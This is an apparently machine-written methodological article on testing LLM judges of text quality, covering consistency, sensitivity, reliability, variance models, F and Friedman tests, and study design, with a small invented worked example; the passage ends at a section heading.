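# Testing LLM judges of text quality: consistency, sensitivity and reliability

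## What an LLM judge is and what the tests ask of it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. An LLM judge is an LLM that receives a text and instructions for scoring it, and returns a score. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, in which the output may be a score, a label, a choice between two texts or a sentence of criticism. Another survey, *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), adds an optional reference answer to the input. Most statistical methods for testing judges require a number for each text, so the simplest case is a judge that scores texts one at a time.

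"LLM judge" means the whole fixed combination of model, prompt, settings and parser (the code that reads the score out of the model's reply). All of these are included because changing any one of them can change the score. The same model can give different scores with a different prompt or a different temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. A different parser can also read a different score from the same reply.

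Gu and colleagues reproduce a prompt for rating a news summary on four dimensions, each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Suppose one dimension is coherence. A script inserts the article and the summary into the prompt and sends it to the model, which returns "Coherence: 4", and a parser stores the 4. The script sends each summary in a separate request, with nothing carried over from earlier ones. The judge has completed one run when every summary has a score.

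People use LLM judges mainly because human readers are slow and expensive. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, list cost, fatigue and subjectivity among the problems with human essay scoring. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are cheap, but they count the words a text shares with a reference text, which is not much use for judging a story. In business research, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research*, describe models that score investor pitches and business plans, work that once took teams of human coders. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, sort the usual justifications into four assumptions, all of which they consider open to challenge: that judges can stand in for human judgment, that they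 are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they save money. Spending records can settle much of the argument about savings, but researchers have to test the judges to find out whether their scores mean anything.

### Consistency, sensitivity, reliability and validity

Consistency is the judge's agreement with itself. A consistent judge gives similar scores when it receives the same summary ten times, so researchers test consistency by repeating the request. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 50 trials per question, where most earlier work had used five or fewer. Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate the variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites measurements in which computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at that setting.

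A judge that gives every text a 4 is perfectly consistent but useless, so a judge also needs sensitivity, meaning that its scores change when the quality of the text changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge's stability under harmless edits places no upper or lower limit on its response to edits that matter. The paper also tested seven judges on scientific claims before and after small edits. Human annotators identified which edits changed only the style and which made the claim go beyond its evidence. Compared at settings where they were stable, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

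In this field, reliability means the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than from the judge or the run. It therefore depends on the texts as well as the judge. For example, if a judge's repeated scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the texts' long-run average scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the texts account for 2.25 of a total variance of 2.50, and reliability is 0.90. If the texts are more similar, and their average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the same judge has a reliability of 0.26.

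*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reasonably reads a reliability of 0.7 as 70% true quality differences and 30% measurement error, but it takes a low value as a sign that the model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that the level depends on the spread of the samples. In Zhu's simulation, which used a related coefficient for yes-or-no checklists, a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% scored from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the answers varied. The objection seems right. A low reliability may result from a poor judge or from texts that differ little in quality, and the coefficient alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

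Validity is distinct from all of these. *Validity*, a chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, defines it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of the scores for a particular use. By this definition, a claim such as "these scores measure coherence well enough to rank summaries" can be valid, but a judge in itself cannot. The claim also needs a settled definition of coherence, because scores are valid only in relation to a specified concept (*LLJ Cards*, 2026).

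Chehbouni and colleagues tie the distinction to the difference between random error, which reduces reliability, and systematic error, which reduces validity. As an example of systematic error, they cite several studies that had judges score the "fluency" of summaries from the SummEval benchmark. One prompt left fluency undefined, another used its own definition, and a third put "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder, at the bottom of the scale. A judge could follow any of these prompts very consistently and still make systematic errors in scoring fluency.

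Sensitivity is the closest of the three properties to validity, because testing it requires someone to establish beforehand which text is better. But a judge can pass a sensitivity test without being valid, as one that rewarded length would if the better texts happened to be longer.

### The score model

All of this can go into one equation. Write *Y* for the score that judge *j* gives text *t* in run *r*:

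```
Y_tjr = μ + T_t + J_j + (TJ)_tj + R_jr + e_tjr
```

In words, score = overall mean + text + judge + text-by-judge + run + residual. Each term after the mean is a positive or negative deviation. Suppose the overall mean is 3.2 and a summary is better than most (+0.9). The judge gives low scores in general (−0.4) and marks this summary down further, which the other judges do not (−0.5). Scores in this run are slightly high (+0.1), and the residual, which is unrepeatable, lowers the score by another 0.3. The score is 3.0. Nobody observes these terms directly, so the analysis estimates them, or more often their variances, from many scores.

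| Term | What it holds | What examines it |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Average over all texts, judges and runs | Outside evidence only, such as human scores |
| T | Text effect | Tests of whether scores follow quality |
| J | Evaluator effect: one judge scores lower or higher overall | Comparison of judges' averages |
| TJ | Disagreement about particular texts, once severity is removed | Test of the text-by-judge interaction |
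| R | Run effect: a whole run shifts up or down | Test for a shift between runs |
| e | What is left over when the same judge scores the same text again | Measures of run-to-run scatter |

Consistency concerns R and e together. Sensitivity concerns T, which should also reflect any known difference in quality. Reliability compares the variance of T with that of the other terms.

The model also shows which effects a given design cannot separate. With one judge under one prompt, J cannot be separated from the overall mean, or TJ from the text effect. This is why Zhu says that such a study cannot isolate the judge. With several judges but a single run, TJ cannot be separated from e, so a real disagreement between judges looks the same as noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), on benchmarks scored by LLMs, notes that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor".

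High reliability does not establish validity, because adding more judges or runs will not expose an error that all the judges share. If every judge favours long texts, the bonus for length is included in T and counts as a genuine difference between texts. If every judge is lenient, the leniency is included in μ.

The size of the judge terms varies widely between tasks. In a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and judges' disagreement about particular items for another 16.7%. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that judges contributed 0.2% of score variance when they graded exam answers with a rubric, and that their scores diverged without one. The gap arises partly because the studies measured different things. Messing's percentages divide up the uncertainty in the benchmark's average, where the differences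 between 141 items have largely cancelled out, while the exam figure is a share of the variance in the scores themselves. Judges also have less to disagree about when an exam has an official answer than when they grade a borderline refusal.

The equation comes from the study of human raters and rests on analysis of variance, Ronald Fisher's method for dividing the variation in a set of measurements among its sources. In *Intraclass Correlations*, Shrout and Fleiss (1979) wrote nearly the same model for people rating patients or other "targets", with terms for the target, the judge, their interaction and error. From it they derived six versions of the intraclass correlation (ICC), a reliability coefficient that is typically a ratio of variances. They warned that the versions can give very different values for the same data, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.91 in their small example. They also noted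 that interaction and error cannot be separated unless each judge rates each target more than once.

Shrout and Fleiss presented their study as a special case of generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues had set out in 1972. Generalizability theory splits the single error term of classical test theory by source (raters, tasks, occasions). Researchers can then use the estimates to work out how many of each a future study needs. Song and colleagues applied the theory to 120 Chinese-language essays scored by two human and seven AI raters, and found the human scores more reliable overall.

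A person who rereads an essay may remember the earlier mark, but a fresh request to a model doesn't include it, and repeats cost only money. With a model as the rater, it is therefore fairly easy to get the separation that Shrout and Fleiss said required repeated ratings.

### Null hypotheses, F ratios and the rest

Some texts, runs or judges will look different from others by chance alone. A hypothesis test measures how surprising the observed differences would be under the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that they are due only to chance.

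Suppose one judge scores three summaries four times each, on the 1-to-5 scale:

| Summary | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 2 |
| B | 4, 2, 2, 4 | 3 |
| C | 3, 5, 5, 3 | 4 |

The null hypothesis is that all three summaries have the same long-run average score. The F ratio tests this by comparing two estimates of the variance of a single score. The first is the average of the variances within each summary's scores, which is 1.11 and reflects only scatter. The second is based on the variance of the three means, which is 1. The variance of a mean of four scores is a quarter that of a single score, so multiplying by four gives an estimate of 4. OpenStax's *The F Distribution and the F Ratio* gives this shortcut for groups of equal size. If the null hypothesis holds, both estimates are of the same quantity and their ratio should be near 1. Here it is 4 / 1.11 = 3.60.

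The same method works for other terms of the score model. SAS's *Introduction to Analysis of Variance Procedures* gives the general rule, which is to divide two variance estimates that would have equal expected values under the null hypothesis and treat a ratio far above 1 as evidence against that hypothesis.

Whether a ratio of 3.60 is far above 1 depends on the amount of data. The p-value puts ratios from different amounts of data on a common scale. It is the probability of getting a ratio at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the model were true. For these scores it is 0.07. A result is usually called "significant" at 0.05 or below, so by that convention the judge has not distinguished the three summaries.

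The 0.07 is easy to misread as the probability that the summaries are equally good, or as proof that the judge scores them the same. In the American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn that a fairly large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. This matters especially for LLM judges, because researchers testing for a shift between runs hope to find no difference. A large p-value in such a test can come from a stable judge or from too few texts. To support a claim of stability, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand.

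A small p-value also needs careful interpretation. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that it is evidence against the whole set of assumptions behind the test, including the assumption that nobody chose the analysis for its result. Trying eight prompts on an LLM judge takes only an afternoon, and a researcher who then reports only the prompt that separated the texts has violated that assumption.

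A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. Summary B scored one point above A on average, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.69 to 2.69. These scores are compatible with no difference and also with a gap of more than half the scale. The "95%" means that over many studies in which the assumptions hold, 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. It is not the chance that this particular interval does. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, finds that readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, though many still overstate the certainty.

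Power is the probability, calculated before a study, that the test will detect a difference of a stated size. If the true averages of three summaries are one point apart and the scores scatter as much as those in the table, four scores per summary give a power of about 51% at the 0.05 level. The test would therefore miss this fairly large difference about half the time. Eight scores per summary raise the power to about 89%.

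Collecting more scores reduces only the errors that vary within the study. If a study uses the same judge and prompt throughout, errors specific to them remain in the average no matter how many scores it includes, even though the interval around that average narrows. In Messing's safety and ideology data, standard errors that ignored choices like these were 53 to 70% smaller than those that accounted for them.

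## Setting up the study: texts, runs, judges and prompts

Researchers have to choose what will vary within a study before they send the first request. In a small invented study, for example, two LLM judges, A and B, score six short stories (T1 to T6) for overall quality from 1 to 10. Each judge completes three runs.

| Text | A, run 1 | A, run 2 | A, run 3 | B, run 1 | B, run 2 | B, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
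| T1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| T2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| T3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| T4 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| T5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| T6 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Later sections analyse these 36 scores. A real study would need more than six stories, but with so few a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. Judge A's scores average 6.11 and judge B's average 4.33. Judge A scores T3 slightly higher than T2, but judge B scores it two points lower.

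### Texts, judges and crossed designs

Reliability rises with the spread of quality in the texts, so the sample should have roughly the same range of quality as the texts the judge will evaluate in use. Almost any judge can separate prize-winning stories from gibberish, so high reliability on such a mixture is a poor guide to how it would handle ordinary student work. *LLJ Cards* recommends testing a judge on a random sample of cases plus some hard ones. Hard cases are good for finding faults, but they change the spread, so it makes sense to calculate reliability on the random sample alone.

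The texts should also be unrelated to one another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, cites DROP, a reading test for language models with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error of the average score three times as large. Testing a judge of fiction on ten chapters of one novel would cause the same problem.

Messing recommends choosing judges by running a small pilot with a broad set of plausible models, then checking each judge's average and how the results change when that judge is left out. More texts are no substitute for more judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that if a judge favours one system's writing, adding texts does not reduce that error. Since the prompt is part of the judge, one model with two prompts counts as two judges.

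In a crossed design, every judge scores every text. In the invented study, B scores every story lower than A does. But if A had scored only T1 to T3 and B only T4 to T6, A would have averaged 4.78 and B 5.44, so B would have looked more generous. Crossing avoids this error. It also makes comparisons more precise, because the analysis can use the difference between two scores for the same text. If the two judges' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference.

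Crossed designs are often too expensive with human judges. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), four LLM evaluators each scored simulated counselling sessions three times and returned every planned rating, while the human experts had different workloads and planned gaps in their ratings. Runs are nested within judges rather than crossed with them. Run 2 of judge A and run 2 of judge B share only a number, so each judge has its own run effects.

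Researchers who compare several prompts should also run every prompt on every text, or at least assign prompts to texts at random. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges react to rewording, describes a mistake of this kind in its own construction. Its code alternated between correct and incorrect answers and rotated through pairs of prompt templates in step, so the right verdict could be predicted from the template pair. A judge that always returned the same verdict would have appeared to strongly prefer some wordings.

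### What makes a run informative

*Ask Which, Not How Good* used three runs because a single run cannot separate scatter between runs from disagreement between judges. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the responses vary, or a stopping rule, such as continuing until the 95% interval for a mean score extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the mean on a five-point scale. That example rule takes about 27 runs for a text whose repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5.

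Each of these runs has to be a new measurement. Lin advises using a provider's programming interface, since chat websites may carry over memory or custom instructions and usually hide the exact model version. Prompt caching, in which the provider stores its processing of the input, is harmless because the model still generates a new reply, but response caching returns the old one. Lin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not cache responses at the time of writing, but a researcher's own software might. Lin suggests turning off response caching or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Turning it off seems better, as even a trivial difference in the prompt can change a score.

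Sometimes repeated runs give identical scores even without a cache. This happened in Zhu's pilot, which scored 20 responses twice. Identical scores give a reliability coefficient of 1.000 however bad the judge is, so Zhu varied the wording of the scoring instructions instead. The resulting coefficient is informative, but imprecise with only three wordings. In simulations of a judge that was deterministic for any given wording, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0.667 to 0.988.

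Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, unless the lower temperature is what is being studied, because the variation may only move elsewhere. For example, suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. It makes sense to test a judge at the temperature at which people will use it.

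Researchers also need a rule for replies that contain no usable score. In *JudgeSense*, one judge declined to score a quarter of the relevance items, while another declined none of the same prompts. Logging such refusals as parsing failures would wrongly attribute them to the output format. Asking the judge again may not produce a score. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which examined judges of an AI dental hygiene coach, found that 54 of 8,400 scores were missing for one model, and rerunning those items at temperature zero reproduced the same gaps. The missing scores made up only 0.6% of the scores but affected 4.4% of the responses, and they clustered in particular judges and criteria.

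One workable approach is to fix the number of retries, count refusals, unreadable replies and off-scale scores separately, and leave any scores still missing blank. If texts with missing scores are dropped, the results describe only texts that every judge could score. *JudgeSense* therefore adds worst-case bounds. These can be too wide to support firm conclusions. On a 1-to-5 scale with a quarter of the scores missing, the average is a full point higher when the gaps are filled with 5s than with 1s.

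### Several texts in one request

Putting many texts into one request saves money because the instructions appear only once, but one score can then affect the next. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three commercial models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals 200 times, each time in one shared context and a new random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. The 95% interval for the gap was 3.9 to 8.9 percentage points, and the other two models showed the same tendency.

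Strictness also varied from batch to batch. Based on Li and Ding's variance estimate for GPT-5.4-mini, a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in an average batch would have about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. Position also mattered, at least for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the model fitted to its ratings, a proposal of average quality is accepted 91% of the time in first position and 42% of the time in second.

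The usual remedy is to shuffle the order many times and average the results. Li and Ding prove that this finds the best proposal if its lead is large enough, but that it can fail when comparing two groups, because acceptance rates do not rise linearly with quality. For example, if a proposal has a 38% chance of acceptance, two others equally far above and below it on the model's quality scale have chances of 68% and 15%, which average about 41%. A group with more varied proposals can therefore have a higher acceptance rate without having higher average quality. In simulations of two groups with equal average quality, the ordinary test wrongly declared a difference 18.1% of the time with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. The error rate rose with more data because the estimate was converging on the wrong value. A regression model with terms for order and batch kept false positives near 5% once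 there were enough batches.

These were accept-or-reject decisions, and Li and Ding say the bias would have to be derived again for numerical scores. Judgements of other kinds of text can also depend on neighbouring items. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) sorted 2,000 items into different random batches of 25. For five small open-weight models, regrouping changed 11–22% of decisions about harmful comments and short exam answers. That was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than renaming the items or rewording the instruction did. Overall accuracy against human labels barely changed, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. More than half of the changed decisions remained after a majority vote over nine reorderings of each batch.

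Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time and caching the shared instructions to recover most of the cost. Since nobody knows beforehand which stories are ambiguous, the invented study uses a separate request for every score.

### Why ten texts remain ten texts

Suppose a judge scores 10 texts 100 times each. As in the earlier reliability example, the texts' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 1.5, and repeated scores for one text have a standard deviation of 0.5. The study has 1,000 scores, but the scores for any one text are nearly the same.

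A formula from survey sampling, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in LLMs, applies to repeated model outputs, measures how much this matters:

```
design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)
```

Here *n* is the number of scores per text and *ρ* is the correlation between scores for the same text, which in this example equals the reliability of 0.90. The design effect is 1 + 0.90 × 99 = 90.1. For estimating the average quality of texts like these, the 1,000 scores give as much information as 1,000 / 90.1, or about 11, independent scores, compared with 10 from a single run.

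Suppose that five of the texts come from one writing course and five from another, and that the courses produce equally good work on average. With only five texts each, the two averages will typically differ by about 0.95 points by chance. A *t*-test that treats the data as 500 independent scores per course, a mistake called pseudoreplication, estimates a typical chance difference of only about 0.09. It would report a "significant" difference in about 85% of such studies, while a correct test at the 0.05 level would do so in 5%.

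The simplest cure is to average each text's scores first and then analyse the ten averages. Further runs do improve those averages, but the gain soon runs out. If *K* is the number of runs and *N* the number of texts, then

```
variance of the overall average = (variance between texts + scatter variance / K) / N
```

With the numbers above, going from one run to infinitely many reduces the variance by only 10%, from 2.50/*N* to 2.25/*N*. Repeats reduce the variance more when chance accounts for more of it. In Miller's example of right-or-wrong answers, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and infinitely many would cut it by two thirds.

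Lin defines the experimental unit as the smallest thing that researchers sample or manipulate independently, so the text is not always the right unit of analysis. The unit is the prompt when a study compares prompts, and the model when it compares models. When several texts share a request, the batch is also a unit, so Li and Ding resample whole batches when they calculate uncertainty.

### Fixed cases and samples

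Those 1,000 scores give a much more precise average if the claim is only about the ten texts themselves, as when a publisher is choosing among ten submitted manuscripts. The texts are then fixed cases, and the standard error of their overall average is 0.5/√1000, or 0.016. If the ten texts are instead a sample from a wider population of manuscripts, the standard error is 0.47, because it also includes uncertainty about which texts happened to be in the study.

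NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction for tests of AI systems. "Benchmark accuracy" covers the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" covers the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also separates the two in its calculations. Its theorems treat the items as fixed, and it resamples items with all their repeats to see how much the choice of items matters.

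Psychologists faced this problem long before LLMs. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) observes that experimenters sampled both people and stimuli, such as photographs of faces, but seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli in their analyses. It shows that ignoring either kind of sampling substantially biases the results, and recommends mixed models, a form of regression that can treat both texts and raters as samples.

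It is harder to decide whether to treat judges as fixed or as a sample. They are fixed if, for example, a school has bought two particular judges and wants to know whether they differ, but they are a sample if they stand for "any reasonable LLM judge". Song and colleagues treated their seven AI raters as a sample. This is a strong assumption, because nobody drew the models at random from a list, and models built from similar data may share their faults. Having few models is also a problem. Lin regards results from fewer than five models as essentially descriptive, and *GYROval* puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8–12% for panels of 11 to 20 models.

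Judges A and B are therefore fixed cases here. Their runs are a sample, since no individual run is of interest in itself. The stories also count as a sample whenever a conclusion is meant to apply beyond these six.

### Criteria, scales and bunched scores

Each criterion needs a definition and a scale, and the choice of scale can affect the scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 numerical scales and converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. Of these scores, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0-to-5 scale. Some of this may be ordinary scatter, since the paper reports two different shares for a scale from 0.74 to 1.48 on the same set of chat prompts, 28.8% in one analysis and 13.8% in another. But scatter cannot explain the most extreme result, an average of 81.5% on a scale from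 6.2 to 7.2, compared with 16.0% on a scale from 6 to 7. A likely reason is that models tend to give round numbers, and a 7 on the 6.2-to-7.2 scale converts to only 80 out of 100.

The choice among ordinary scales is less clear. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the best agreement with people on a 0-to-5 scale, but cites earlier work in which human raters were more consistent on finer scales. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, compared a 1-to-5 with a 1-to-10 scale on pairs of answers where GPT-4 had preferred one. On the coarser scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs. On the finer scale, ties fell to 27.1%. The model ranked more pairs in the same order as GPT-4, but the share it ranked in the opposite order also rose, from 7.4% to 11.7%.

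Most of the judges in that study bunched their scores near the top of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites other studies in which judges' scores bunched in the middle. A pilot will show where a given judge's scores bunch on a given set of texts.

When scores bunch together, analysis of variance can fail to detect differences between texts. If a judge gives 9 or 10 to every competent story, the averages lie close together and the F ratio is small. Coarse steps can also inflate the F ratio, because rounding makes repeated scores identical when a judge's scatter is much smaller than one step. If three stories receive scores of 7, 7, 7; 7, 7, 7; and 8, 8, 8, the variance within stories is zero and the F ratio is infinite. The judge may in effect have been wavering between 6.6 and 7.4 on the first two stories, or not wavering at all, and the scores would be the same either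 way. Analysis of variance also assumes equal scatter for every text, but scores near the end of a scale tend to scatter less than those in the middle.

Rank-based tests such as Friedman's use only the order of the texts within each run, so the step from 5 to 6 need not mean the same as the step from 8 to 9. Ties are still a problem. In judge B's first run, T2, T4 and T5 all score 5. They occupy third, fourth and fifth place from the bottom, so each gets rank 4. Without a correction for ties, Friedman's test gives p-values that are too large. Even with one, the test can't detect differences between texts that the scale is too coarse to show. Ordinal regression, which treats scores as ordered categories, is another option.

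Girrbach and colleagues instead avoid the rounding by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives a 7 a probability of 0.6 and an 8 a probability of 0.4, the score is 7.4. This method matched or beat the ordinary 1-to-10 score for most of the models they tested, but it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. It also creates a new judge, whose scores need to be tested separately.

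### Fixing the tests and documenting the judge

Each additional criterion brings another chance of a false positive. With five independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 23%, and with ten tests it is 40%.

Holm's correction keeps that overall chance at or below 5%. Suppose tests on five criteria give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and stops at the first failure. The first two pass, but 0.020 is above 0.0167, so only two criteria count as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and controls the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Its limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three criteria count as significant, compared with four if no correction is used.

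Lin recommends naming one or a few main tests in advance and applying Holm's correction to those. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a larger exploratory set of tests whose size is known, while results from an open-ended search should be reported as intervals, without claims of significance. The plan should also state the margin for any equivalence test. Plans do change, and *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* used both corrections in its additional analyses and openly stated that it had specified these after a preliminary look at the models.

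Prompt development is hard to plan because it involves trial and error. Lin proposes refining the prompt on one set of texts and confirming it on another, and registering the plan in two stages, first before prompt development and then before the main data collection. Lin also asks researchers to disclose the prompts they abandoned.

*LLJ Cards* turns this kind of record into a form with 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial stage, the final judge and the evaluation of its scores. For the final judge, researchers fill in the model's family, version and size, the date of access, the sampling settings, the full prompt and how the final score is computed. The date matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Lin also recommends keeping every raw reply so that someone else can check the parser later. None of the questions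 directly covers the number of runs or the number of missing scores, so researchers who use the cards in a consistency study should add both.

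## Testing for a shift between runs

Because every score comes from a fresh request, a run effect must come from something that affects all the requests in one run, such as a silent update to the model or a change in the provider's servers. Three runs completed within an hour leave little time for such changes. Testing whether a judge drifts over a month requires runs spread across that month.

A shift between runs matters when someone compares this week's scores with last month's, or compares scores with a fixed pass mark. Comparisons between texts within one run are unaffected, because the shift moves all their scores equally.

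### The F test with texts as blocks

In the invented study, judge A's scores averaged 6.00 in run 1 and 6.17 in each of runs 2 and 3. The null hypothesis is that all three runs have the same long-run average. The standard test is a two-way analysis of variance, with texts and runs as the factors.

Statisticians call this layout a randomized block design. A block is a group of measurements that share a source of variation the researcher wants to set aside. NIST's *Randomized block designs* calls such sources "nuisance factors". The University of Texas at Austin's *Randomized Complete Block Designs* gives the example of a trial of five wheat varieties on eight plots of land, where each plot is a block. Here each story is a block, because some stories are much better than others regardless of the run.

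The run averages differ from the overall average of 6.11 by −0.11, +0.06 and +0.06. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0185. Multiplying this sum by six, the number of stories, and dividing by two degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of runs) gives a run mean square of 0.056.

The residual is the part of a score that the story's average and the run's deviation do not explain. T1 averages 3.33 and run 2's average is 0.06 above the overall average, so the model predicts 3.39 for T1 in run 2. The judge gave it a 4, which leaves a residual of 0.61. The squares of all 18 residuals add up to 3.89. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (6 − 1) = 10 degrees of freedom gives a residual mean square of 0.389.

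| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.111 | 2 | 0.056 |
| Residual | 3.889 | 10 | 0.389 |

The F ratio is 0.056 / 0.389 = 0.14, and the p-value is 0.87. The run averages differ less than scatter alone would usually cause.

Blocking by story makes the test much more sensitive. An analysis that ignored which story each score belonged to would have a residual mean square of 3.31, because it would count the differences between good and bad stories as noise. A shift between runs would then have to be almost three times as large to produce the same F ratio.

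The model assumes that a run shifts every story's score by the same amount. If one run gave weak stories higher scores and strong stories lower scores than the other runs did, the analysis would include that pattern in the residual, because one score per story per run is not enough to separate it from random variation. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses the same test with judges in place of runs.

### The Friedman test

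The Friedman test also checks for a shift between runs, but it uses only the order of the runs within each story. T1 scored 3, 4 and 3, so run 2 gets rank 3 and the other two runs each get 1.5, the average of ranks 1 and 2. Over the six stories, the ranks add up to 11 for run 1 and 12.5 for each of the others. Without a run effect, each sum would be 12 on average. After a correction for ties, the test statistic is 0.33, which gives a p-value of 0.85 under a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom.

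The chi-squared comparison is rough with so few stories. NIST prefers a version that runs the two-way analysis of variance on the ranks. For judge A this gives F = 0.14 and p = 0.87, the same as before. The results match here because each story received two equal scores and one that was a point away, so the ranks hold the same information as the scores. The two tests can disagree when a few scores are far from the rest, and the Friedman test is then the safer choice.

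### Why a high p-value does not establish consistency

Some very bad judges would pass this test. A judge that gave random scores would pass about 95% of the time at the 0.05 level, because its expected score would be the same in every run.

The test can miss even a complete reversal in a judge's scores. Suppose judge A had given its run 1 scores in the opposite order in run 2, so that T1 got 8 and T6 got 3, and had repeated its run 1 scores in run 3. All three runs would average 6.00, so F would be 0 and the p-value would be 1.

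A judge that gives every text a 7 has no run effect either. Its F ratio is zero divided by zero, so software returns an error or a blank, but a single 8 is enough to produce a plausible p-value. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score research proposals. One of them, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Its replies were readable and its justifications were specific to each proposal, so a casual check would have found nothing wrong. Zhang and Yang warn against summarising a version change by the change in average score. The new version was more lenient on average, but the bigger change was that 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different.

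These judges pass because the test compares only averages over texts. An average can hide large differences between items, even when it is an average of instability itself. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two judges chose between pairs of answers many times, and each reversed its verdict about 14% of the time on average. But each judge had a reversal rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions, while one judge never changed its verdict on eight questions and the other never did on ten. Checking how steady individual scores are requires a direct measure of scatter, such as the standard deviation of a text's repeated scores or an ICC.

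The test can also miss a real shift. Suppose one of judge A's three runs really scored half a point higher than the other two. With six stories and a residual variance of 0.389, the F test would detect this about 22% of the time. It would miss even a full-point shift in almost a third of studies.

Researchers in other fields often make the same mistake. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. It estimates that 76 to 85% of such articles treated the finding as a sign that there was no effect, and that only 4 to 8% raised the possibility of an effect that the study had failed to find. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) advises reporting a high p-value only as a lack of statistical significance. For judge A, that means reporting that the study found no statistically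 significant difference between runs.

### Three runs over 2,306 maritime replies

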